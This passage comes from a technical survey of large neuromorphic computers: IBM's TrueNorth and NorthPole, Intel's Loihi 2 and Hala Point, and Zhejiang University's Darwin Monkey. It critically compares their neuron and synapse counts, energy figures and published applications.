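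The one-kilowatt limit would have been very hard to meet. If each of the 100 trillion synapses carried 10 spikes a second, the machine would process a quadrillion synaptic events every second, and a kilowatt would allow one picojoule for each. At TrueNorth's 26 picojoules per event, the same network would draw 26 kilowatts.

DARPA spent $17.0 million on SyNAPSE in fiscal year 2010, $23.7 million in 2011 and $29.6 million in 2012. For 2013 it first planned to spend another $24 million, partly on designing the 100-million-neuron system. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2* (2013) halved that sum and left out the large system. DARPA actually spent $6.8 million in 2013, requested nothing for later years and began to describe the programme in the past tense. It gave no reason in its requests for the cut, which came before IBM had announced its chip.

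IBM's share was about $53 million, according to the company's announcement in Design & Reuse's *New IBM SyNAPSE Chip Could Open Era of Vast Neural Networks*. HRL's first contract was worth up to $16.2 million, according to the award notice in DARPA's *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008).

### How a spike crosses a core

IBM made a single core with 256 neurons in 2011. Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, recalls that the team had promised a chip with 1,024 cores but decided that November to quadruple that number. They cut the core's area to a fifteenth and its power consumption to a hundredth, and put 4,096 cores on one chip in a 64-by-64 grid.

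Each core has 256 inputs, called axons, and 256 neurons. Between them is a crossbar, a grid with one row for each axon and one column for each neuron. Every crossing holds a single bit, which is 1 if that axon connects to that neuron and 0 if it doesn't. A core therefore has 65,536 possible synapses, and the chip has 268 million. (The usual figure of 256 million counts in units of 1,048,576, the exact number of neurons.)

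Time advances in ticks, normally one millisecond long. When a spike reaches an axon, the core reads that axon's row to find which neurons should receive it. *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) points out that one message can therefore serve all 256 neurons, so the chip carries up to 256 times less traffic than if it sent a message to every synapse.

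The single bit doesn't determine how strong a synapse is. Each axon has one of four types, and each neuron has four weights, one per type. *TrueHappiness* (2016) gives the rule for adding up the inputs to neuron $j$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \sum_{i=1}^{256} a_i \, b_{ij} \, s_j(g_i)$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ are the neuron's stored voltage before and after the core adds the inputs. For each axon $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if a spike has arrived and 0 if not, $b_{ij}$ is the bit in the crossbar, $g_i$ is the axon's type, and $s_j(g_i)$ is the neuron's weight for that type. After the sum, the neuron applies its leak and fires if the result exceeds the threshold.

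Suppose a neuron has a stored voltage of 2, a leak of 1 per tick and a threshold of 4. Spikes arrive on three axons of different types, to which the neuron assigns weights of 3, 1 and −2. If the crossbar connects the neuron only to the first two axons, the voltage becomes 2 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 5 and the neuron fires. If the crossbar also connects it to the third, the voltage is only 3 and the neuron does not fire.

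A neuron that fires sends its spike to one axon, in any core, after a delay of 1 to 15 ticks. Every spike and every crossbar entry is 0 or 1, so the core never has to multiply, which saves energy and space. The results are also exactly repeatable. Modha reports that IBM's software simulator, Compass, matched the chip spike for spike, so programmers could develop applications long before the first chips arrived. On the BrainScaleS wafers, by contrast, the Heidelberg group had to retrain a network to suit the circuits it ran on.

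### What 256 inputs and four weights rule out

*Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) gives the memory of one core as 12.75 kilobytes. The crossbar takes up 8 kilobytes, which leaves about 150 bits per neuron for its voltage, weights, threshold, delay and destination. This division of memory is fixed in the silicon, so a user can't exchange unused neurons for more synapses, which is possible on SpiNNaker.

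A TrueNorth neuron can have at most 256 inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, twelve times too many for one neuron to take in. Reproducing a neuron from mouse cortex, with about 10,000 synapses, would require the inputs of 40 cores. A designer would have to divide the inputs among intermediate neurons and combine their outputs, but those neurons pass on spikes rather than exact sums, so the result would differ from that of one large neuron.

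Outputs are restricted too. Each neuron sends its spikes to a single axon, so it can reach up to 256 neurons, all in one core. If neurons in two cores need the signal, the programmer has to use a second neuron to copy it.

A less obvious problem is that each neuron has only four weights, however many inputs it uses. In an ordinary trained network, a neuron with 256 inputs can have 256 different weights. *A Noise Filtering Algorithm for Event-Based Asynchronous Change Detection Image Sensors* explains that a neuron must give the same weight to all the axons of one type. It can ignore some of them by setting their crossbar bits to 0, but it can't respond a little more to one than to another. Each weight is stored with 8 or 9 bits, depending on the source.

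*TrueHappiness*, a paper on recognising emotions, describes getting round this by sending the same input in on several axons of different types. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and −8, for example, a neuron can produce any whole number from −8 to 7 by connecting to the right combination of four axons. But each input then takes up four of the core's axons, so the core accepts 64 inputs instead of 256.

Programmers also had to train their networks elsewhere and translate them for the chip. An earlier method learned a probability for each connection, then set each crossbar bit to 0 or 1 at random with that probability. *Improving energy efficiency and classification accuracy of neuromorphic chips* (2016) changed this method to learn the bits directly, which avoids errors from the random draw.

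Some networks, such as the convolutional networks that dominated image recognition at the time, fit these limits well. Each artificial neuron in a convolutional network takes input from a small patch of the layer below. A patch of 3 by 3 positions with 28 values at each position supplies 252 inputs, just within the limit. Models of cortex fit badly, as do networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

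*Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) criticises the design because any synapse that a network doesn't use is wasted silicon. If the neurons in a core use an average of 50 inputs each, about 80 percent of the crossbar is unused. The paper also notes that the synapses can't learn while the chip runs, although the programme's name included both "adaptive" and "plastic". Modha hoped to add learning to later cores.

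### A million neurons without the ten billion synapses

TrueNorth met DARPA's target of a million-neuron processor, as Modha announced. But the 2012 request also called for 10 billion synapses, and TrueNorth has one thirty-seventh as many. Because the chip covers 4.3 square centimetres, it has about a quarter of the planned neuron density and less than one percent of the planned synapse density.

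The density originally planned depended on a new kind of memory. DARPA's programme summary describes early work on nanometre-scale electronic synapses whose strength could change, and in 2012 the agency was still choosing between novel memory and conventional circuits. TrueNorth uses conventional memory cells, which Samsung made in a standard 28-nanometre process. This was a sensible way to get a working chip, but each cell takes up far more room than the planned synapses would have.

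DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) emphasises the chip's low power consumption, under 100 milliwatts, and its possible use in drones, ground robots and remote sensors, but does not mention the missing synapses. The programme summary likewise defines the goal as low-power computers that scale to biological levels, whereas in 2008 DARPA had written about creating intelligent machines.

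### Tests on images and gestures

IBM's first demonstration was a network that found and classified several objects in a video. Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza report in *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* that the chip drew 63 milliwatts while processing 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames a second, or about 2 millijoules per frame. Modha put the chip's efficiency at 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. At 70 milliwatts, this comes to 3.2 billion operations a second, equivalent to 12 spikes a second at every synapse on the chip.

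Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook and had done much to develop convolutional networks, criticized the approach in a Facebook post that August. He wrote that networks of integrate-and-fire neurons had never come close to the best accuracy on any task of interest, and gave ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as an example. He argued that a good result on ImageNet needed signals with about 8 bits of precision, but a spike carries only one. A neuron could send a more precise value by firing several times and letting the receiver average the spikes, but this would slow the computation.

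Averaging adds delay at each layer. An 8-bit signal can take 256 values, so a neuron that can fire at most once per tick needs 255 ticks to convey a value as a number of spikes. That is about a quarter of a second at TrueNorth's normal speed, and the next layer would then need another quarter of a second.

IBM answered with new results in 2016. Steven Esser and colleagues trained convolutional networks from the start to work with one-bit signals and TrueNorth's limited weights, so the chip didn't have to average spikes over hundreds of ticks. *REMODEL* says the networks matched or nearly matched the accuracy of the best conventional networks on standard tests. *Deep Versus Wide Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition on Neuromorphic System* (2018) reports that the chip classified 1,200 to 2,600 small images a second and drew at most 275 milliwatts, which works out at more than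 6,000 images per joule.

High accuracy required more than one chip. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Esser and colleagues classified 83.4 percent of the images correctly with one chip and 89.3 percent with a network that needed nearly eight. The best conventional result in their comparison was 91.7 percent.

This was a good answer to LeCun's general claim, because a spiking chip had come within a few points of the best accuracy at very low power. It was a weaker answer on ImageNet, because the test pictures were much smaller than ImageNet photographs usually are and fell into far fewer categories. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) gives their size as 32 by 32 pixels. The networks also lacked most of what makes spiking neurons distinctive, since the exact timing of a spike no longer carried information. They were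 closer to conventional networks with one-bit signals, which supports LeCun's doubts about the usual kind of spiking network.

The same review gives SpiNNaker's figure as 167 images per second per watt, on 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. TrueNorth's figure of 6,000 is 36 times as high, on slightly larger colour images. This ratio is only a rough guide to the benefit of fixing the neuron model in hardware, because the tasks differ and SpiNNaker's chips were made with a much older process.

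TrueNorth seems best suited to event cameras, which send a signal only when a pixel's brightness changes, so their output already resembles spikes. *Application of Event Cameras and Neuromorphic Computing to VSLAM* describes a 2017 system that recognised ten hand gestures with 96.5 percent accuracy. It took a tenth of a second per gesture and drew 0.18 watts, so each gesture used 18 millijoules. A year later its developers used eight chips and two event cameras to judge depth, and reported 200 times the energy efficiency of competing systems. An ordinary processor could do either job, but would drain a small robot's battery sooner.

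### From one chip to an unbuilt rack

TrueNorth chips can connect directly to their neighbours on all four sides, and a spike can travel to a core on another chip the same way it travels to a nearby core. Merolla and colleagues said this design could scale to a sheet of any size. By the time of the announcement, IBM had already built a board with 16 chips. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* gives the board's power as 1 watt.

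Modha's next goal was a rack of 4,096 chips with 4 billion neurons, a trillion synapses and a power draw of about 4 kilowatts. At 70 milliwatts each, the chips would draw less than 300 watts, so most of the power must have been for the rest of the rack.

IBM seems never to have built the rack. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory received a 16-chip system in 2016, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory received a 64-chip system in 2018. The largest system was apparently one from 2015 with 128 chips. *Deep Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Chips for Big Data Analysis* mentions it in a single sentence and doesn't describe any network that ran on it.

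| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's hardware target for 2012 | 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 | Not given |
| TrueNorth chip, 2014 | 1 million | 268 million | 256 | 0.07 watts |
| 16-chip board, 2014 | 17 million | 4.3 billion | 256 | 1 watt |
| 128 chips, 2015 | 134 million | 34 billion | 256 | Not given |
| Planned rack of 4,096 chips | 4.3 billion | 1.1 trillion | 256 | 4 kilowatts |
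| IBM's long-term goal | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 10,000 | 1 kilowatt |

The 128-chip system had 3 percent of the neurons planned for the rack. That was more than the 100 million DARPA had once wanted for a multi-chip system, but each neuron had 256 synapses instead of the 10,000 HRL had described.

The rack would have held about four billion neurons, four times the billion-neuron goal, and nothing in the chip's design obviously prevented it. IBM's long-term goal would have been much harder to reach. About 9,500 TrueNorth chips would hold its 10 billion neurons, but its 100 trillion synapses would take 373,000 chips, with a total area of about 160 square metres, too many to fit in a shoebox.

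Modha compared TrueNorth to ENIAC, the American computer of the 1940s, and admitted that conventional programs were useless on IBM's chip. IBM had to create a programming language, a library of algorithms and a teaching curriculum for it. Brain-sized networks were easier to try out on IBM's supercomputers. Modha's group had simulated such networks there since before TrueNorth existed, and other scientists disputed IBM's comparison of one of them to a cat's cortex. A customer for a four-billion-neuron rack would have needed a task that suited 256 inputs per neuron, and by 2016 IBM's best results came from image networks that fitted on one to eight chips.

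### NorthPole: the memory without the spikes

IBM presented NorthPole, the next chip from Modha's group, in October 2023. Like TrueNorth, it keeps memory beside the circuits that use it. The chip has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, and it doesn't need to fetch weights from outside while running a network.

NorthPole drops almost everything else about TrueNorth's neurons. It runs conventional networks, multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results, using 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. It has no thresholds or spikes, and any two inputs can have different weights. The 8-bit option has the precision LeCun said ImageNet required. IBM gives no neuron count for NorthPole because the size of a network depends on how many weights fit in memory.

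IBM tested NorthPole on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying ImageNet photographs. The chip processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a 2017 GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process, and responded in 1/22 of the time. The similar process makes this a fairer comparison of architectures, but it is less fair to the newer GPUs that customers could buy in 2023. LeCun had named ImageNet as the test nine years earlier, and the group could now run it quickly and efficiently.

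The limited memory matters more for language models. At 4 bits per weight, one chip can hold at most 448 million weights, so even a small model must be split across several chips. In 2024 IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and produced each token (a word or part of a word) in under a millisecond. IBM reported that this was 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient GPU in its comparison. The most capable language models are much larger, and a model with a trillion weights would need more than 2,200 chips for the weights alone.

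By late 2025 the group had assembled 288 cards in a single rack that draws 30 kilowatts. It can run three copies of an 8-billion-weight model from IBM's Granite family and deliver a token to each user every 2.8 milliseconds. IBM described the rack as a research prototype. In 2026 the newest post on Modha's website was still about this rack. Modha had used the same site in 2014 to set out the plan for a rack of four billion neurons.

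## Hala Point: Intel's machine with 1.15 billion neurons

IBM's group gave up spiking neurons after TrueNorth, but Intel kept them and built a much larger machine. Hala Point has 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips and room for 1.15 billion neurons, in a case the size of a microwave oven. Sandia National Laboratories received it in early 2024. Its neurons can have only about 111 synapses each on average. The applications researchers have described in detail ran on 32 Loihi 2 chips or fewer.

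### From Loihi to Hala Point

Intel announced the first Loihi chip in 2017. It has room for 130,000 neurons, according to Intel's *Beyond Today's AI*. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) describes the chip as fully digital, with 128 cores and three small conventional processors that translate between spikes and ordinary data.

In March 2020 Intel announced Pohoiki Springs, a system of 768 Loihi chips that outside researchers could use remotely. An early job was nearest-neighbour search, which means finding the stored items most similar to a new one. That October, Intel and Sandia signed a three-year agreement. Sandia would start with a 50-million-neuron system and later receive one that could exceed a billion. (Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* calls the smaller system Pohoiki Springs, but Intel's machine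 of that name had twice as many neurons.)

Loihi 2 followed in 2021, together with Lava, an open-source framework for programming it. The chip can hold about a million neurons.

| | Pohoiki Springs, 2020 | Hala Point, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 768 | 1,152 |
| Cores | 98,304 | 140,544 |
| Neurons | 100 million | 1.15 billion |
| Neurons per core | About 1,000 | About 8,200 |
| Synapses | About 100 billion | 128 billion |
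| Maximum power | Under 500 watts | 2,600 watts |

Most of the growth in neurons came from fitting eight times as many into each core. Hala Point has over 11 times as many neurons as Pohoiki Springs but only about 28 percent more synapses, based on the first Loihi chip's roughly 130 million synapses, or 1,000 per neuron.

### Inside a Loihi 2 core

A Loihi 2 core handles incoming spikes and delays much as a SpiNNaker core does, but it keeps the weights in its own memory rather than in memory shared by the whole chip. At every step, the core runs a short program for each neuron that reads the accumulated input, updates the neuron's state and determines whether the neuron fires.

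Users write these programs in the chip's assembly language, so they can replace the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with another model, which TrueNorth's users could not do. The programs use whole numbers and fixed-point fractions, as on the first SpiNNaker machine.

A Loihi 2 spike can also carry a number of up to 32 bits, which Intel calls a graded spike. If a spike with the value 5 arrives through a synapse of weight 3, the core adds 15 to the neuron's input. Because one message can carry an 8-bit value, LeCun's objection to TrueNorth's precision doesn't apply, but the core has to multiply for each synapse. Graded spikes also make the neurons less like biological ones.

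Loihi chips can change a network's weights while it runs, using local learning rules. A local rule uses only information available at the synapse, such as how recently the neurons on either side fired. It might strengthen a synapse whenever the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Intel hopes that such learning will let future language models learn from new data without periodic retraining, but the largest published applications on Loihi 2 all use fixed weights.

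The cores work through the time steps together. Instead of lasting a fixed millisecond, as on SpiNNaker, each step ends as soon as every core has finished its work. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, estimate the length of a step as

$$T = \max(t_{\text{neurons}},\; t_{\text{synapses}},\; t_{\text{memory}},\; t_{\text{links}},\; t_{\text{sync}})$$

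The first three terms are the times the busiest core takes to update its neurons, process its synapses and read its weights. The fourth is the time the busiest link between cores takes to carry its messages, and the last is the minimum time the cores need to synchronise. One overloaded core or link can therefore slow the whole network. In tests on a single chip, the estimated and measured times had a correlation of at least 0.97. The arrangement of the cores also affected the run time. When the researchers placed a layer of neurons in a simple rectangle, traffic made the run time grow faster than the size of the layer.

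Every core has a fixed amount of memory. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the maximum as 8,192 neurons per core and explain that a core fits fewer neurons if each has more variables. Multiplying 8,192 by Hala Point's 140,544 cores gives 1,151,336,448, so Intel's 1.15 billion assumes that every core holds the maximum. The figure is also slightly high because it counts 122 cores per chip, while users report having 120.

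### What 111 synapses per neuron allows

Hala Point has 128 billion synapses and 1.15 billion neurons, or about 111 synapses per neuron. That is about one percent of the roughly 10,000 per neuron in mouse cortex. If each neuron had 10,000 synapses, 128 billion would be enough for 12.8 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has in its cortex.

Even 111 synapses per neuron seems to require the smallest possible weights. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) gives the synaptic memory as 128 kilobytes per core. That makes 18.4 gigabytes for the whole machine, or 1.15 bits for each of the 128 billion synapses. Loihi 2 normally stores weights with 1 to 8 bits. At 8 bits, the memory would hold only 16 synapses for each of the 1.15 billion neurons, with nothing left for delays or routing.

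Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but says the machine is not intended for modelling brains. Its shortage of synapses therefore matters less, since many engineering problems need only a few connections per neuron. But the shortage makes the animal comparisons nearly meaningless as a guide to what the machine can do.

### "20 times faster than a human brain"

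According to Intel, Hala Point can run all 1.15 billion neurons "20 times faster than a human brain" and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. These figures compare its speed with that of biological neurons, so at 20 times real time, it simulates one second of activity in 50 milliseconds. By the same measure, BrainScaleS is 10,000 times faster than a brain. Hala Point's higher speed doesn't mean that it does more work than a human brain, which has about 75 times as many neurons and far more synapses.

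In its announcement, Intel doesn't name the network behind the figure or give the length of its time steps. The figure may come from the machine's peak rate of 240 trillion neuron updates a second, or about 209,000 per neuron. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates per simulated second, so the machine would run about 21 times faster than real time. If Intel got the number this way, it measures how fast the cores can update neurons and doesn't account for a network with heavy traffic.

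Intel reports over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on conventional deep networks, and up to 20 quadrillion operations per second in total. According to the small print, the test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each and received random noise as input. Intel removed nine out of ten connections and used neurons that send a message only when their value changes enough, so that about 10 percent were active at a time.

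These totals almost certainly include operations that the machine skipped. Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses a second, or 760 trillion operations if a multiplication and an addition count separately, and the advertised 20 quadrillion is 26 times that. But with a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the neurons active, only one percent of the full network's operations remain, which the machine can easily perform. Counting only those, the efficiency would be about 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt, or 13 picojoules per synaptic event, which is between the published figures for Darwin3 and TrueNorth.

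Counting skipped work is fair if the reduced network performs the same task as the full one. A network that processes random noise has no task, so the test can't show how much accuracy a real network would lose. Hala Point would also be less efficient on a less sparse network.

### A fruit fly's brain on 12 chips

The most demanding brain simulation on Loihi 2 so far is of a fruit fly. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues at Sandia built it from a map of the connections in an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, leaving 15 million connections, and simulated the neurons with a version of the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

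The main difficulty was that the connections were spread unevenly. Most neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356, and no core had enough memory to store the most connected neurons in the usual way. In the group's first layout, a neuron sent one message to each core that contained any of its targets, and the core distributed the spike to those targets. This layout took 20 chips, and the group had to cap the number of inputs per neuron at 4,096.

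Many of a neuron's inputs have the same weight, so in their second layout the group stored one entry for each distinct weight and let every sender with that weight share it. This worked because all the connections also have the same delay, which means that spikes arriving through synapses of equal weight have the same effect. The largest number of entries for any neuron fell from 10,356 to 165, and the whole network fitted on 12 chips. But a neuron then had to send a separate message to each of its targets, and the connections could no longer learn individually.

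To test the simulation, the group stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and recorded which other neurons fired. Average firing rates over ten runs mostly matched those from Brian 2, a standard simulation program. A few differed because the chip version capped the largest weights and delivered the sugar signals more simply. The group confirmed this by reproducing the differences in software with the same changes.

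They then measured how long it took to simulate one second, first in the sugar experiment and then with every neuron firing at a set rate. They ran STACS, a second simulation program, as eight parallel processes.

| Activity | Brian 2 | STACS | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar experiment | 4.42 s | 2.66 s | 0.054 s | 0.012 s |
| 1 spike a second | 10.13 s | 5.30 s | 0.277 s | 0.178 s |
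| 10 spikes a second | 11.49 s | 11.47 s | 1.75 s | 1.41 s |
| 40 spikes a second | 13.99 s | 25.68 s | 5.79 s | 4.80 s |

In the sugar experiment, Loihi 2 was 82 times faster than Brian 2 with the shorter steps and 356 times faster with the longer ones. Only about 0.3 percent of the neurons were active, which is ideal for event-driven hardware. At 40 spikes a second, Loihi 2 was only two to three times faster, and the chips ran well below real time. They could run in real time at 5 spikes a second but not at 10.

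The comparison would be more informative if it included a GPU. Wang and colleagues argue that GPUs perform worse when connections are irregular, but they also note that many AI networks in everyday use are larger than the fly's brain. A GPU might therefore have done much better than the two programs they tested.

This experiment also gives a more realistic estimate of Hala Point's capacity. The 12 chips have 1,440 usable cores, so each core held an average of 96 neurons, not 8,192. At that density the full machine would hold 96 fly brains, or about 13 million neurons. The fly network has roughly 110 connections per neuron, almost the same as Hala Point's average, so extra connections can't explain the gap. The group ran out of room for the programs that route outgoing spikes, even though an average of 44 percent of each core's memory was still free. Better routing could raise the density,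 but probably not by the factor of 85 needed to reach 8,192 neurons per core.

### A language model on 24 chips

Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. Most language models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes longer as the text grows. This model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which suits neurons that store their own state. Its weights have only three possible values (positive, zero or negative), so additions can replace most multiplications.

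The model has 24 blocks, and the group put each on its own chip. They compared it with two models of similar size on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, and with two models on an H100, a large data-centre GPU. These are the results for texts of 8,000 tokens:

| Model and hardware | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Tokens read per second | Energy per token read |
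|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 J | 6,632 | 3.7 mJ |
| Llama-style model, Jetson | 15.2 | 0.81 J | 2,258 | 7.6 mJ |
| Qwen model, Jetson | 15.4 | 0.84 J | 3,861 | 4.4 mJ |
| Original model, H100 | 13.2 | 9.9 J | 51,600 | 1.4 mJ |
| Conventional model, H100 | 21.3 | 6.8 J | 55,400 | 4.3 mJ |

Loihi 2 was the fastest and most efficient at writing text, which a model has to do one token at a time. The H100 was about eight times faster at reading, because it can process many tokens together. All the tests were run with a single user, which puts GPUs at a disadvantage, as in the SpiNNaker2 gesture test. The 24-fold energy advantage over the same model on an H100 is therefore relevant to a device with one user, but it wouldn't hold in a data centre serving many users at once.

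The Jetson comparison also has weaknesses. The Qwen model is larger and much better, averaging 51 percent on six language tests against about 40 percent for the adapted model. The two Jetson models used 16-bit numbers, while the Loihi version used 8-bit weights. Abreu and colleagues left the first and last layers off the Loihi chips. These layers convert between tokens and the numbers inside the model, and the last one would need seven more chips.

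The group's measurements are more worrying for scaling up. From a single-chip test, the group had estimated that the model would use 59 millijoules per generated token. The 24-chip version used 405 millijoules, almost seven times as much, and ran at 58 percent of the expected speed. Encouragingly, the slowdown levelled off after about five chips, and the group expected to recover much of the lost efficiency.

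The model would take up 31 chips with the last layer included. At that density, Hala Point could hold a model with about 14 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable language models have.

### Solving physics equations at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories acquired Hala Point mainly for scientific computing, with money from the US nuclear weapons programme. Sandia had already used a board of eight first-generation Loihi chips to solve equations approximately by simulating many random paths. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Theilman and Aimone, 2025) deals with the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate things like heat flow and how structures bend.

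The method divides an object into a mesh of small pieces and turns the physics into a large set of linear equations, $Ax = b$. Each unknown in $x$ is a value, such as temperature, at one point of the mesh. Because each point directly affects only its neighbours, most entries in the matrix $A$ are zero.

Theilman and Aimone assigned 8 or 16 spiking neurons to each mesh point. The entries of $A$ set the weights between neurons at neighbouring points, and $b$ sets a constant input to each neuron. When they fire, half the neurons at a point raise its estimated value and the other half lower it. The network settles into a firing pattern in which the estimates approximately solve the equations. An early version always settled slightly off the right answer, so the researchers gave each neuron an extra variable that adds up the remaining error over time and corrects for it.

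The number of connections per neuron stays about the same as the mesh grows, which suits Loihi 2 much better than cortex's connectivity does. Users can also convert problems from standard engineering software without training a network.

On one Loihi 2 chip, the researchers solved a standard test problem with up to 967 mesh points. The answers differed from those of a conventional solver by about 4 percent on average and 8 percent at most, mainly because of the chip's limited numerical precision. An ordinary processor was up to twice as fast as Loihi 2 with one common method and 10 to 20 times as fast with another. The researchers estimated that Loihi 2 used significantly less energy and expected this advantage to grow with larger problems.

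They also spread a mesh of 10,123 points over 32 chips. For a problem of fixed size, doubling the cores almost halved the time, up to several hundred cores. Beyond that, each core had too little work to justify the extra communication. When the problem grew with the number of cores, the time stayed nearly constant up to a point. These results are a good reason to try larger machines, though 32 chips are less than 3 percent of Hala Point.

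Sandia Lab News (2026) reported that neuromorphic computers were "proving surprisingly adept" at such mathematics. That is fair if it means only that the method works. An engineer who needs an accurate answer quickly would still choose the ordinary processor.

### Has anything filled Hala Point?

Intel's test with random noise probably came closest. Its network had about 30 million neurons, less than 3 percent of the machine's capacity. But even after Intel removed most of the connections, about 6.2 billion 8-bit weights remained, enough to fill a third of the synaptic memory. The machine also had to store where each connection led, so the network may have occupied most of the cores.

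Nobody seems to have published a useful application that fills Hala Point, or one that uses close to a billion neurons. When the machine arrived, Sandia's Craig Vineyard said the team was still developing algorithms to use it efficiently, because no system of that size had existed before. His colleague Brad Aimone expected the advantages of neuromorphic computers to show best "at realistic brain-like scales", and said researchers had been forced to think small because the hardware was new.

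Aimone's argument is reasonable, since some benefits might appear only in large networks and nobody could have looked for them earlier. The results so far give it mixed support. The equation solver kept most of its efficiency as it spread over more chips, but the language model lost a good deal. Communication could become a bigger problem on the full machine. Intel says the total bandwidth is 3.5 petabytes a second between cores but 5 terabytes a second between chips, or 1/700 as much. A network whose distant parts constantly exchange spikes would therefore be much harder to run than one that communicates mostly within chips.

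### Intel's programme in late 2026

Researchers were still using Loihi 2 in October 2026, when *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) described a simulation of a tiny worm's 302-neuron nervous system and called the chip Intel's "recent" research processor. In January, Timcheck and colleagues had written that the largest Loihi 2 system, which is still Hala Point, has 1,152 chips. They also promised a fuller performance model that would include power.

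Press-release sites reported a successor called Loihi 3 that same month, but neither Intel nor Sandia seems to have confirmed its existence or specifications. On an undated page about the programme, Intel still describes turning its research prototypes into products as work for "the coming years", much as it did when it announced Hala Point in 2024.

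## Darwin Monkey: two billion neurons in Hangzhou

In August 2025, Zhejiang University in Hangzhou presented Darwin Monkey, a computer that supports more than two billion spiking neurons, almost twice as many as Hala Point. According to the university's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), it has 960 Darwin3 chips in 15 servers and typically draws about 2,000 watts. Its Chinese name is Wukong, after the Monkey King of legend.

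The university calls Darwin Monkey the first brain-inspired computer with more than two billion neurons on a dedicated neuromorphic chip. This description excludes the SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden, which has a nominal 5 billion neurons, because it uses general-purpose processors.

The team has published detailed measurements for single Darwin3 chips and for a wafer that carries 64 of them, but there are only announcements for the full machine.

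### From 2,048 neurons to two billion

The computer scientist Pan Gang leads the programme. Its first Darwin chip held up to 2,048 neurons and 4.2 million synapses, enough to connect every neuron to every other, according to insideHPC's *China Develops Darwin Neuromorphic Chip* (2016). The researchers used it to classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity and planned to link many copies into networks of millions of neurons.

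Darwin Mouse followed in September 2020. The university built it with Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, from 792 Darwin 2 chips. eHangzhou's *World's largest brain-like computer developed in Zhejiang* (2020) reported 120 million neurons and nearly 100 billion synapses, and said the team had used the machine with several robots in flood rescue. But *Darwin-S* (Deng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) gave a figure of 72 billion synapses, which is probably more reliable because it comes from a technical paper by members of the team. China Daily reported an average power of 350 to 500 watts.

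| System | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Darwin chip | 1 | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 2,048 |
| Darwin Mouse, 2020 | 792 | 120 million | 72 billion | 600 |
| Darwin3 chip, 2023 | 1 | 2.35 million | 100 million | 43 |
| DarwinWafer, 2025 | 64 | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 43 |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | 960 | 2.26 billion | Over 100 billion | About 44 |

Darwin Monkey has 19 times as many neurons as Darwin Mouse but only about 40 percent more synapses. Almost all of the growth in neurons came from the Darwin3 chip, which holds roughly 16 times as many neurons as a Darwin 2 chip and perhaps a tenth more synapses.

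### What the macaque comparison leaves out

Zhejiang University says the machine's neuron count "approaches that of a macaque brain". A macaque has 6.4 billion neurons, so the machine has about a third as many, though more than the 1.7 billion in the macaque's cortex.

Darwin Monkey matches a macaque much less closely in synapses than in neurons. If each neuron in a macaque's cortex has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, the cortex has 1.7 to 17 trillion, or 17 to 170 times as many as Darwin Monkey. The neuron count also leaves out how the neurons are wired and how closely each one resembles a real cell.

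Some news reports left out these distinctions. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* put the machine roughly on par with a macaque's "neural structure", although it has far fewer synapses. eHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) credited it with "advanced thinking abilities", but the university's announcement includes no test of thinking. Pan was more modest in an interview with the science writer Wang, describing brain-like computing as still only partial imitation, like a child who has drawn the outline of a figure but not yet the face. Wang also wrote that a mature Wukong was still in the future.

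### A neuron in two instructions

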